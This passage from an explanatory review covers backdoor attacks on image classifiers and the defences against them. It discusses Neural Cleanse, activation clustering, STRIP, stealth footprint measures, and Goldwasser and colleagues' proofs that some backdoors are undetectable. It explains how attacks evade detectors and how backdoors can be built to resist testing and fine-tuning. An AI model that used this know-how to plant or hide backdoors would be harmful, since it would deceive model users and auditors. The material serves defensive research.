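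An attacker can also plant several backdoors with different targets. When more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes were targets, the outlier test became unreliable. All the target classes still had smaller patterns than the others, but small patterns were too common to count as outliers.

Some attacks generate a different trigger for each image. The inequality δ(t) ≤ |T| does not apply to these attacks, because there may be no single small pattern that works on all images. The different triggers may still affect the network's features in similar ways.

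### The smallest change in features

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, search for that common effect. They take the features just before the last layer and look for the smallest vector s that, added to the features of every clean reference image, would give them all the label k. If zᵢ is the feature vector of image i and wₖ holds the last layer's weights for class k, the problem is

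minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (wₖ − wⱼ)ᵀ(zᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

The condition leaves out the last layer's biases. For each class j, only the image furthest from meeting the condition matters. With 2,500 reference images and ten classes, this reduces 22,500 conditions to nine.

With two classes, one can solve the problem by hand. Suppose wₖ − wⱼ has length 5 and its dot product with the worst image's features is −10. The shortest s then points along wₖ − wⱼ and has length 10/5 = 2. If training had moved the boundary so that the dot product was −4, a length of 0.8 would be enough. The general problem is convex, so a solver can find the minimum, whereas a search over pixels may stop at a pattern that isn't the smallest. However, there may be no real image with the features zᵢ + s.

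Iwahana and colleagues reason that backdoor training pulls the target class's boundary towards the clean data, so that class's s should be unusually short. They score each class by the length of its s, measured in standard deviations from the mean over all classes. The table compares one clean network per dataset with networks backdoored by six attacks. The last column gives the lowest possible score, −√(C − 1) for C classes.

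| Dataset | Lowest score, clean network | Target class's score, backdoored networks | Threshold | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| GTSRB | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 | −2.0 | −6.5 |
| TinyImageNet | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 | −3.5 | −14.1 |

The method identified the target class in every case. The attack with a different trigger for each image had the most extreme score on all three datasets, so triggers that differ in pixels can share a short route to the target region in feature space. The CIFAR-10 scores look modest only because they can't go below −3.

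Some classes are close to the others without any backdoor. In the clean TinyImageNet network, two classes scored −2.45 and −2.35, so a threshold of −2.0 would have flagged both. One of them also had the second-lowest score in four of the six backdoored networks, which suggests that its closeness to the other classes comes from the data. A threshold of −3.5 avoids these two false alarms, but one clean network per dataset is too few to estimate how often it would raise others.

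After finding the target class's s, Iwahana and colleagues repair the network by fine-tuning it on clean images to give the correct label to both zᵢ and zᵢ + s. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 99.7% to 2.4% and clean accuracy from 93.7% to 92.2%. An existing fine-tuning method, FT-SAM, did slightly better on both measures. Accuracy can fall further with their method, as it did by 5.7 points for the BadNets network for TinyImageNet. The method also assumes a single target class.

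### Triggered inputs lie deeper inside

In *MDTD*, Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023) measured how far clean and triggered images are from the nearest boundary. They added random noise to 200 images of each kind to estimate the certified radius, the largest distance within which the network keeps giving the same label. Across five datasets and six triggers, the triggered images had the larger average radius in 29 of 30 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.015 for clean images, 0.308 for a blended trigger and 0.875 for a BadNets patch. Several triggers had an average of 0.893 with almost no spread. That is probably the largest value the procedure could return, so the true distances may be larger.

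The exception was a nearly invisible trigger on traffic signs. Its average was 0.239, against 0.308 for clean images. This difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance.

Triggered images can be far from the boundary even when clean ones are close to the target region, because a trigger can move an image well past the boundary. In the toy classifier, the clean input (−1, 0, 0) is 0.5 away from region B. If the trigger set t to 2 instead of 1, the triggered input would be 1.5 away from leaving B, but the clean input's distance from B would stay the same.

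Abad and colleagues found a similar overshoot in a network's features. They took the average features of triggered images, μ_trig, and of the same images without the trigger, μ_clean, and estimated the direction in which the trigger moves them:

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

They then moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along d. The average probability of the target class was about 7% at the start, 90% after 60% of the distance to the triggered features, and nearly 100% at the full distance. Most images therefore crossed the boundary well before the full distance.

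Rajabi and colleagues' measurements are compatible with this, but they don't show that clean images are close to the target class, because the boundary nearest a clean cat image may be the one with the dog class. Rajabi and colleagues also report only one clean average per dataset, although each trigger had its own network, so the figures can't show whether planting a backdoor brought the boundary closer to clean images.

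Rajabi and colleagues use the distance to detect triggered inputs. They estimate the smallest change that would alter an image's label and flag the image if the estimate is unusual compared with those for 500 clean images. Their score combines the share of triggered images flagged with the share of clean images not flagged, and 1 is perfect. When the trigger was a white square on flower photographs, the score was only 0.08 to 0.5, depending on how they estimated the distance. They attribute the low scores to the white flowers in the clean data.

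The detector can also fail when a network is less confident about triggered images. In one such test on CIFAR-10, the score for the white square fell from 0.77 to 0.16. Rajabi and colleagues call the attack impractical because its ASR also fell, but the ASR was still 71%, which is high enough to do harm.

### What "close" means

One experiment by Abad and colleagues seems to contradict the idea that clean inputs lie close to the target region. They changed every colour value of clean images by up to 8 levels out of 255, choosing the changes only to make the correct label less likely. The target was among the least common resulting labels, with a share of about 1% in one CIFAR-10 network, whereas most of the images should have received it if its region were the nearest. Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor region is "persistent but not near for most inputs".

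Whether a clean input is near the target region depends on the distance measure. The table compares a BadNets trigger, a white 3 × 3 patch, with the largest perturbation allowed in this test, for a CIFAR-10 image with colour values from 0 to 1.

| Measure | White patch, at most | 8 levels on every colour value |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values changed | 27 | 3,072 |
| Sum of all changes | 27 | 96 |
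| Straight-line distance | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Largest single change | 1 | 0.03 |

Adding the patch is a short route to the target region by the first two measures but a long one by the last two. Neural Cleanse adds up mask values, so it favours patterns that cover few pixels, even if they change those pixels a lot. It also requires one pattern to work on nearly all images, while Abad and colleagues chose a new perturbation for each image. A backdoor can therefore create an unusually small shared pattern without making the target the nearest class to any particular image.

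### Other triggers for the same target

The pattern that Neural Cleanse finds can differ from the attacker's trigger. In the traffic-sign network, it found a pattern of size 14.7 in the same place as the original 16-pixel square. But in a face-recognition network with a square trigger of 3,481 pixels, it found a pattern of size 311 in a different part of the image.

This matters for repairs. Wang and colleagues tried to repair that face-recognition network by switching off the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the pattern they had found. That pattern's ASR fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Fine-tuning the network to label images with the found pattern correctly reduced the original trigger's ASR to 3.7%. In another test, a traffic-sign network had nine triggers for the same target. One round of detection and repair dealt with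 only one, and it took three rounds to bring the ASR of all nine below 5%.

Abad and colleagues argue that backdoor training inevitably produces such alternative triggers. Under their definition, a trigger need not be the pattern used in training. To find others, they search for small changes to each image that make the target label more likely and move the features along d. They test this on three image datasets, with two architectures and four attacks.

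The alternative triggers found by the search often worked better than the original. In a CIFAR-10 network with a warping backdoor, the warp had an ASR of 60.3%, while the alternatives reached 100% with changes of up to 32 levels. Alternative triggers also still worked after the networks were repaired. After BAN, which fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons, the original triggers' ASR on CIFAR-10 was 9% to 21%, but newly computed alternatives succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. After NAD, which trains the network to imitate a clean one, the ASR was 8% to 10% for the original triggers and 63% to 85% for the alternatives.

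Fine-tuning on the alternative triggers with correct labels didn't help much either. In a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, the triggers used for the repair still had an ASR of 97.7% afterwards, and triggers found by a new search had an ASR of 97.2%.

These routes may not all come from the backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested the original triggers on clean networks, where the attack success rate was close to chance, but they don't report running the new search on clean networks. Ordinary networks are usually vulnerable to adversarial perturbations of this size, so the search might succeed without any backdoor. The search also computes the alternatives separately for each image, whereas an attacker can reuse a sticker.

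Movement along d is weak evidence that a perturbation uses the backdoor, although Abad and colleagues regard it as a sign of this. They find that moving along d mainly raises the target class's score, so any perturbation that raises this score is likely to move the features partly along d, even if it has nothing to do with the backdoor. Their search also rewards movement along d directly, which makes finding it in the results less informative.

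A low ASR after a repair shows only that the tested trigger no longer works. The backdoor may still be there, as the face-recognition network with two very different triggers shows. A more informative test would run the same search on the repaired network and on a clean network that has been through the same repair. If the target class is still much easier to reach in the first network, the backdoor has probably survived.

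## Traces beyond clean accuracy, and what formal undetectability means

A backdoor that barely affects clean accuracy may still leave traces in the triggered images, in the features the network computes from them, and in the network's weights. Tajalli and colleagues call such a trace a *footprint*, defined as a measurable difference between clean and backdoored behaviour. They distinguish it from *latent stealthiness*, which is how hard it is to tell a backdoored system from a clean one by any method. Nobody can measure latent stealthiness, because nobody has a complete list of methods. A small footprint shows only that one measurement found little difference.

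### One measure for each kind of footprint

In input space, the simplest measure is the straight-line distance between an image and its triggered version:

‖T(x) − x‖₂ = √(Σ (change in each colour value)²)

On CIFAR-10, with colour values from 0 to 1, a BadNets patch moves an image by 2.84 on average, while BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels, moves it by only 0.53. The sum of the absolute changes is larger for BppAttack, at 24.6 compared with 13.2 for the patch. The patch changes a few values a lot, whereas BppAttack changes each value by an average of about two levels out of 255.

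In feature space, the silhouette score measures how clearly two groups of points separate. For one point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and b its average distance to the members of the other group. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score is the average of s over all points. If one group lies at 0 and 1 on a line and the other at 5 and 6, the score is 0.80. If the groups lie at 0 and 2 and at 1 and 3, so that they interleave, it is −0.25. Tajalli and colleagues compare the poisoned training images with the clean ones, after using t-SNE to flatten their features to two dimensions. A high score means that the network represents the two groups differently even though it gives them the same label.

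The parameter-space measure concerns *channels*. A convolutional layer slides many small filters over its input, and each filter produces a grid of activations, which is one channel. If aⱼ(x) is the grid that channel j produces for image x, its trigger-activated change is

TACⱼ = average over x of ‖aⱼ(T(x)) − aⱼ(x)‖₂

Tajalli and colleagues report the largest TAC value in the last convolutional layer, so a high value means that at least one channel reacts strongly to the trigger. TAC is debatable as a parameter measure, because computing it requires the trigger and the activations but not the weights. A trigger also changes the activations of a clean network, so TAC, like the ASR, needs a baseline, and the study's table of TAC values has none. The study also measures the channel Lipschitz bound, which uses only the weights. This bound is an upper limit on how much a channel's output can change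 when its input changes by one unit.

### Activation clustering

The activation clustering method of Chen and colleagues (2018) lets a user who has the training set look for traces of a backdoor in the network's features without knowing the trigger. A poisoned road-sign network gives the same label to a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a yellow note, but it detects speed-limit features in the first and stop-sign features plus the trigger in the second.

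Chen and colleagues train the network on the untrusted data, run every training image through it again and record the features just before the output. For each label, they compress these features to ten numbers per image and split the images into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each image to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.

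When Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each MNIST class, the clusters matched the true division into clean and poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels the same way reached only 58.6%, so the network's own processing makes the two groups easy to separate. In a class that combined 7s, 8s and 9s and contained poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s, the clusters still separated poisoned from clean images rather than one digit from another. The researchers suggest this is because the network never had to learn to tell a 7 from an 8, but did have to tell both from a 4.

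Because k-means always returns two clusters, the user has to decide whether one of them consists of poisoned data. Chen and colleagues tested three criteria for deciding this on ten classes from two image datasets and a set of film reviews, each in a clean and a poisoned version.

| Criterion | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
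| Silhouette score of the two clusters | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Reclassification score | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 316 |

The reclassification score uses a new network, trained without the suspect cluster, to label the excluded images. The score is the number of these images that receive their given label divided by the number that receive the most common other label. The new network classifies most poisoned images as their source class, so their score is nearly zero. The score separated all ten pairs by a wide margin, but it requires training a second network.

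The silhouette score takes less computation but is less reliable. Chen and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. A threshold of 0.12 would miss two of the ten poisoned classes and flag none of the clean ones. Chen and colleagues also say that a class always scored higher when it was poisoned, but the warning-sign class scored 0.09 whether poisoned or clean.

All these tests used visible triggers and false labels, and the poison made up at least 9% of the affected class. Clean-label poisoning should defeat the reclassification test, because a correctly labelled image that is reclassified as its true class still matches its given label. The method also doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model, because the poisoned images stay with whoever trained it.

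### STRIP

STRIP checks inputs one at a time while the model is in use. As Tajalli and colleagues describe it, the defender superimposes an incoming image on several clean ones and measures the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one class. Consistently low entropy across the blends suggests that the incoming image contains a trigger.

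Suppose the incoming image is a ship, and the defender blends it with a cat, a truck and other pictures. If the model gives four classes equal probability for a blend, its prediction has an entropy of 2 bits. If the ship carries a trigger and the model still gives the target class 97% and one other class 3%, the entropy is 0.19 bits. Rajabi and colleagues found that triggered images often lie deep inside the target region, which would explain why blending doesn't move them out of it.

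STRIP needs neither the training set nor the weights, but it can detect a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger and the trigger still works after blending. A bright patch loses contrast but keeps its shape. A slight warp or faint overlay may become too weak to activate the backdoor, and the entropy would then look normal. Tajalli and colleagues likewise expect defences that inspect only the inputs to miss sufficiently subtle triggers.

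### Ten attacks with similar clean accuracy

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli and colleagues, October 2026) applies many such measures to ten attacks on four image sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The main comparison uses ResNet18 networks. Nine attacks poison training examples, and the study tests each at two poisoning rates on each image set, which gives 72 configurations. The tenth, DFBA, edits a finished model without using any data and adds one configuration per image set, for a total of 76.

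BadNets uses a patch as its trigger, Blend uses a faint overlay, WaNet uses a warp, and DFST uses a filter that changes the picture's style. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend are variants designed to keep the features of triggered and clean images mixed. Narcissus and Grond leave the labels correct and compute their triggers by optimisation. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates as shares of the whole training set. It uses the lower rate for the two adaptive attacks because their backdoors worked poorly at 5%.

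| Attack | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | ASR | Pixel distance | Silhouette score | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.7% | – | – | – | – |
| BadNets | 5% | 94.5% | 100% | 2.84 | 0.51 | 3.90 |
| Blend | 5% | 94.3% | 99.8% | 4.92 | 0.47 | 3.05 |
| WaNet | 5% | 93.4% | 98.5% | 1.42 | 0.38 | 10.7 |
| BppAttack | 5% | 94.4% | 99.8% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 8.50 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.3% | 94.5% | 92.2% | 6.77 | 0.05 | 3.94 |
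| Adap-Blend | 0.3% | 94.6% | 87.9% | 4.97 | 0.15 | 4.58 |
| DFST | 5% | 95.0% | 100% | 10.8 | 0.52 | 6.41 |
| Narcissus | 5% | 94.4% | 100% | 9.98 | 0.49 | 6.23 |
| Grond | 5% | 94.7% | 92.9% | 1.62 | 0.44 | 2.43 |
| DFBA | none | 94.3% | 100% | 2.99 | – | 413 |

Apart from WaNet, every backdoored network has accuracy within 0.4 points of the clean network's, a difference that could easily be due to chance on 10,000 test images. WaNet's accuracy is 1.3 points lower, which is about four standard errors. Accuracy alone therefore does not distinguish most of the backdoored networks from the clean one.

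The other columns vary far more. Pixel distance differs by a factor of 20 between BppAttack and DFST, and DFBA's TAC is 170 times Grond's. BppAttack changes the image much less than BadNets does, but its poisoned images are just as clearly separated from clean ones in feature space, and its TAC is twice as high. Adap-Patch nearly eliminates the separation in feature space but needs one of the larger changes to the image.

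The table lists no baseline ASR, which matters most for the optimised triggers of Narcissus and Grond.

### How far the measures agree

If all these measures captured a single property called stealth, they would rank the attacks in roughly the same order. Tajalli and colleagues test this with Spearman's rank correlation. For n attacks without ties, where d is the difference between an attack's two ranks,

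ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A rank correlation ρ of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, −1 means they are in reverse order, and 0 means they are unrelated. For the ten attacks in the CIFAR-10 table, the squared differences between the ranks for pixel distance and for TAC add up to 182, so ρ is 1 − 1092/990, or about −0.10. You could predict almost nothing about a trigger's TAC from how visible it is.

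The study does this for every pair of measures. Each figure below is an average over all pairs of the given kind, with every measure oriented so that a higher value means a larger footprint.

| Measures compared | Average within each dataset | All 76 configurations pooled | 95% interval, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Feature with feature | +0.61 | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
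| Parameter with parameter | +0.50 | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Input with feature | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Input with parameter | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Feature with parameter | +0.42 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

Measures agree better within a space than across spaces. The average gap in agreement is 0.50, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.62. Some of the agreement is automatic, because several measures are calculated from others. Without those derived measures, the gap falls to 0.35 but is still clearly above zero.

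The study's title is based on the correlation of −0.28 between input and parameter measures. Tajalli and colleagues describe it as a trade-off, in which attacks that barely change the input can leave large traces in the parameters. The pooled interval includes zero, so the data support the weaker claim that a small change to the image doesn't imply a small trace in the parameters.

The strongest single relation across spaces is a clearly negative one between the sum of pixel changes and TUP, a measure the study introduces. TUP divides each channel's TAC by the value for a clean network and multiplies the result by the Lipschitz bound. A larger trigger usually changes a clean network's activations more, which raises the divisor and lowers TUP, so part of this relation may come from TUP's formula.

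A real trade-off is still plausible, because a trigger half as large needs twice the weight to move a linear model's score by the same amount. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly conjecture that in deep networks, triggers that change few pixels have to rely on more influential features. They tested 17 defences against 12 attacks designed to be hard to notice in the inputs or features, and found that defences that examine the parameters could counter these attacks. They attribute this to prominent neurons that the backdoor depends on. Their result doesn't independently confirm the October study, because Xu and Picek co-wrote both papers.

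BppAttack had the smallest footprint in input space, Adap-Patch in feature space and Grond in parameter space. To combine the measures, Tajalli and colleagues ranked the configurations on each dataset, with 0 for the smallest footprint and 100 for the largest. BppAttack averaged 15 in input space but 67 and 70 in the other two. Grond was the most balanced, averaging 42, 33 and 19 in input, feature and parameter space. Two of the study's authors helped to design Grond, though the study publishes its code and data.

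Grond's low parameter score might look suspicious to an auditor who knew what was normal for similar networks. On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz bound was 6.09 for the clean network and 3.60 for Grond's. In 15 repeated runs, Grond's bound stayed between 3.44 and 4.60, while the lowest among 28 networks with other backdoors was 6.04. The study counts Grond's lower bound as a smaller footprint than the clean network's because it treats zero as the ideal value, but an unusually low bound is also a footprint if the term means a difference from clean behaviour.

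### A failed backdoor also looks quiet

A failed attack leaves little to detect. With 5% of Imagenette poisoned, BppAttack had an ASR of 73.6% and a TAC of 59.2. With 0.3% poisoned, its ASR was 1.0% and its TAC was 0.39, the lowest in the table. Ranking attacks by TAC alone would therefore make this failed attack look the stealthiest.

Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated their ranking without the weak attacks. Requiring an ASR of at least 60% removed 15 configurations, and requiring 80% removed 25, but the same attacks came first in each space both times. However, Adap-Patch and Grond each had only one configuration left at 80%, so the researchers trained both attacks 14 more times with different random seeds and target classes. Every Adap-Patch run had a lower silhouette score than all 28 comparison networks, and every Grond run had a lower Lipschitz bound. The runs overlapped with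 the comparison networks on TAC and one of the feature measures.

Even among attacks that worked, those that left the smallest traces in feature and parameter space had lower attack success rates. The two smallest traces in parameter space came from Grond networks on CIFAR-10, with success rates of 77% and 93%, whereas attacks with rates close to 100% left larger traces. There was almost no such tradeoff in input space, where BppAttack and DFBA combined small changes with nearly perfect success rates.

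The study has other limits. Most configurations were trained only once, and across repeated runs TAC and the Lipschitz bound typically varied by about 17%. Ranking four attacks by the Lipschitz bound gave almost unrelated orders from one seed to the next. The parameter measures apply only to convolutional networks, and the feature rankings for a vision transformer agreed only loosely with those for ResNet18.

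Nearly all the measures require the trigger or the list of poisoned images. They show researchers where a known backdoor has left traces, but a user who has neither can't compute them. A high TAC therefore doesn't mean that the user could have found the backdoor. The study also tested ten defences. Each tended to do better against attacks that leave large traces of the kind it looks for, and no single defence's results could measure an attack's overall stealth.

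### Undetectability as a game

An eleventh defence might find a backdoor that ten others missed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, therefore define undetectability against all efficient tests, including those nobody has invented yet. They take the definition from cryptography, where it amounts to a game.

A referee flips a coin. If it lands heads, the referee runs an honest training algorithm, and if it lands tails, the attacker's algorithm. The tester receives the resulting model and has to guess which it was. The tester's *advantage* is

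|P("backdoored" if it is backdoored) − P("backdoored" if it is clean)|

where "backdoored" is the tester's verdict. Someone who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and someone who is always right has an advantage of 1. An advantage of 0.2 means that the tester can win 60% of the games.

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of the security parameter n, a number that sets how hard the secret is to find. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other such power, as 2⁻ⁿ does. The tester knows both algorithms but not the attacker's secret key, which plays the role of the trigger. With the key, the tester could easily detect the backdoor by triggering an input and checking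 whether the label changes.

How hard the game is depends on what the tester may look at, and Goldwasser and colleagues define three versions:

| Access | What the tester gets | Everyday counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Averages over ordinary data, such as accuracy | Reading a test report |
| Queries | The model's output for any input the tester chooses | Using a model through a remote interface |
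| Weights | The full description of the model | Downloading a model |

Good clean accuracy amounts to passing the statistics version with a single statistic. A model that passes the query version must also have good clean accuracy, because a tester could use queries to detect a drop. But a model with good clean accuracy can still fail the query version. The BadNets networks that Su and colleagues studied on ImageNet-10 had nearly normal accuracy, yet slice plots, which use only queries, revealed their backdoors.

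### What Goldwasser and colleagues prove

If one-way functions exist, for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect through queries alone. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. Someone with the backdoor's key can slightly change any input so that the model gives the output they want. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even with query access to both.

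This holds even for someone who can read the backdoored model's weights. They may be able to tell from the weights that the model has a backdoor, but they still can't use it. The same backdoor can therefore be undetectable through a remote interface but easy to recognise once someone downloads the model.

The result for testers who can see the weights is stronger but much narrower. It covers random Fourier features, a method that gives a network one hidden layer of random weights and trains only the output layer. No efficient tester can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar result for another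 network with one hidden layer. Neither result covers the image classifiers in ordinary use, because all of their layers are trained.

The backdoor for random Fourier features also has a weakness that the general one doesn't. Its trigger is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after triggering can work out the key.

### Why no efficient query-based plot could succeed

A slice plot requires only the labels a model gives to chosen points, and *Model X-ray*, the detector by Su and colleagues, computes a score from 200,000 such labels. The procedure is therefore a tester with query access. If it could distinguish clean models from backdoored ones with more than a negligible advantage, it would contradict the theorem.

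Suppose someone plots a model with such a backdoor next to the original. The plots can differ only if the two models disagree on at least one of the plotted points. Finding such a point is infeasible without the key, so the chance of hitting one is tiny. If it were 2⁻¹⁰⁰ per point, the chance of hitting at least one among all 200,000 points would be at most about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁵, so in practice the two plots would be identical.

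A finer grid, a wider frame or a better choice of planes wouldn't help as long as the procedure stays efficient, because a plotting method that often hit a point of disagreement would be an efficient way to find such points, which the theorem rules out. The same applies to decision maps that use only the model's outputs. But someone who already has a triggered input can plot a plane through it.

The theorem doesn't conflict with the successes of slice plots, because it concerns an attacker who delivers a finished model. The backdoors in those plots mostly came from poisoned training data, and their effects evidently spread to inputs without the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning won't produce backdoors that are undetectable to someone with access to the weights, because existing defences can find its statistical traces. They prove that no efficient detector catches every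 backdoor, but many backdoors are easy to catch, so their statement that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" goes too far.

The guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as n grows, and the input has to be longer than n. For a particular network with small images, the theorem alone doesn't establish how much work detection would take.

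Two papers from May 2026 try to extend the weight-access result to ordinary image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* contains a proof for convolutional networks and vision transformers. The proof assumes that a statistical problem called Sparse PCA is hard, and it compares the backdoored model with a clean one with random noise added to its weights. In the second paper, Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that their own backdoor is undetectable, and they object that training would not naturally produce the first paper's noise-added weights.

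### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A user can disable a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for models whose output is a number between −1 and 1. The user adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the outputs. If a triggered input is close to the original, the two sets of noisy copies are almost the same, so their average outputs are too. This holds however the attacker built the model.

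The cost depends on the size of the trigger. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ on every colour value, and the trigger moves the input by a distance δ. The two averages then differ by at most

2(2Φ(δ/2σ) − 1)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. To guarantee that an average of +1 can't fall below zero, σ has to be at least 0.74δ. For the BadNets patch, with δ = 2.84, that means noise with a standard deviation of 2.1 on colour values that run from 0 to 1, which would obliterate the picture. Even BppAttack would require 0.39. These figures guarantee protection against any model at all, and a particular backdoor may stop working with much less noise. An attacker who knows σ can also choose a trigger large enough to get past it, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out.

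Further training is a more familiar remedy, but it has no such guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. Fine-tuning would leave that network's backdoor intact. Ordinary backdoored networks are not built this way, and fine-tuning often weakens their backdoors.

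Testing can't confirm that a backdoor has been removed if the backdoor was undetectable to begin with. The user needs either a proof that covers every trigger up to a certain size, which the noise method provides, or control over how the model is made. To give the user that control, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the hired trainer prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. This proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those alone can plant a backdoor. Producing it takes considerably more computation than the training itself. It also requires the user to specify the whole algorithm in advance, so it doesn't help someone who relies on the hired firm's expertise to choose one.
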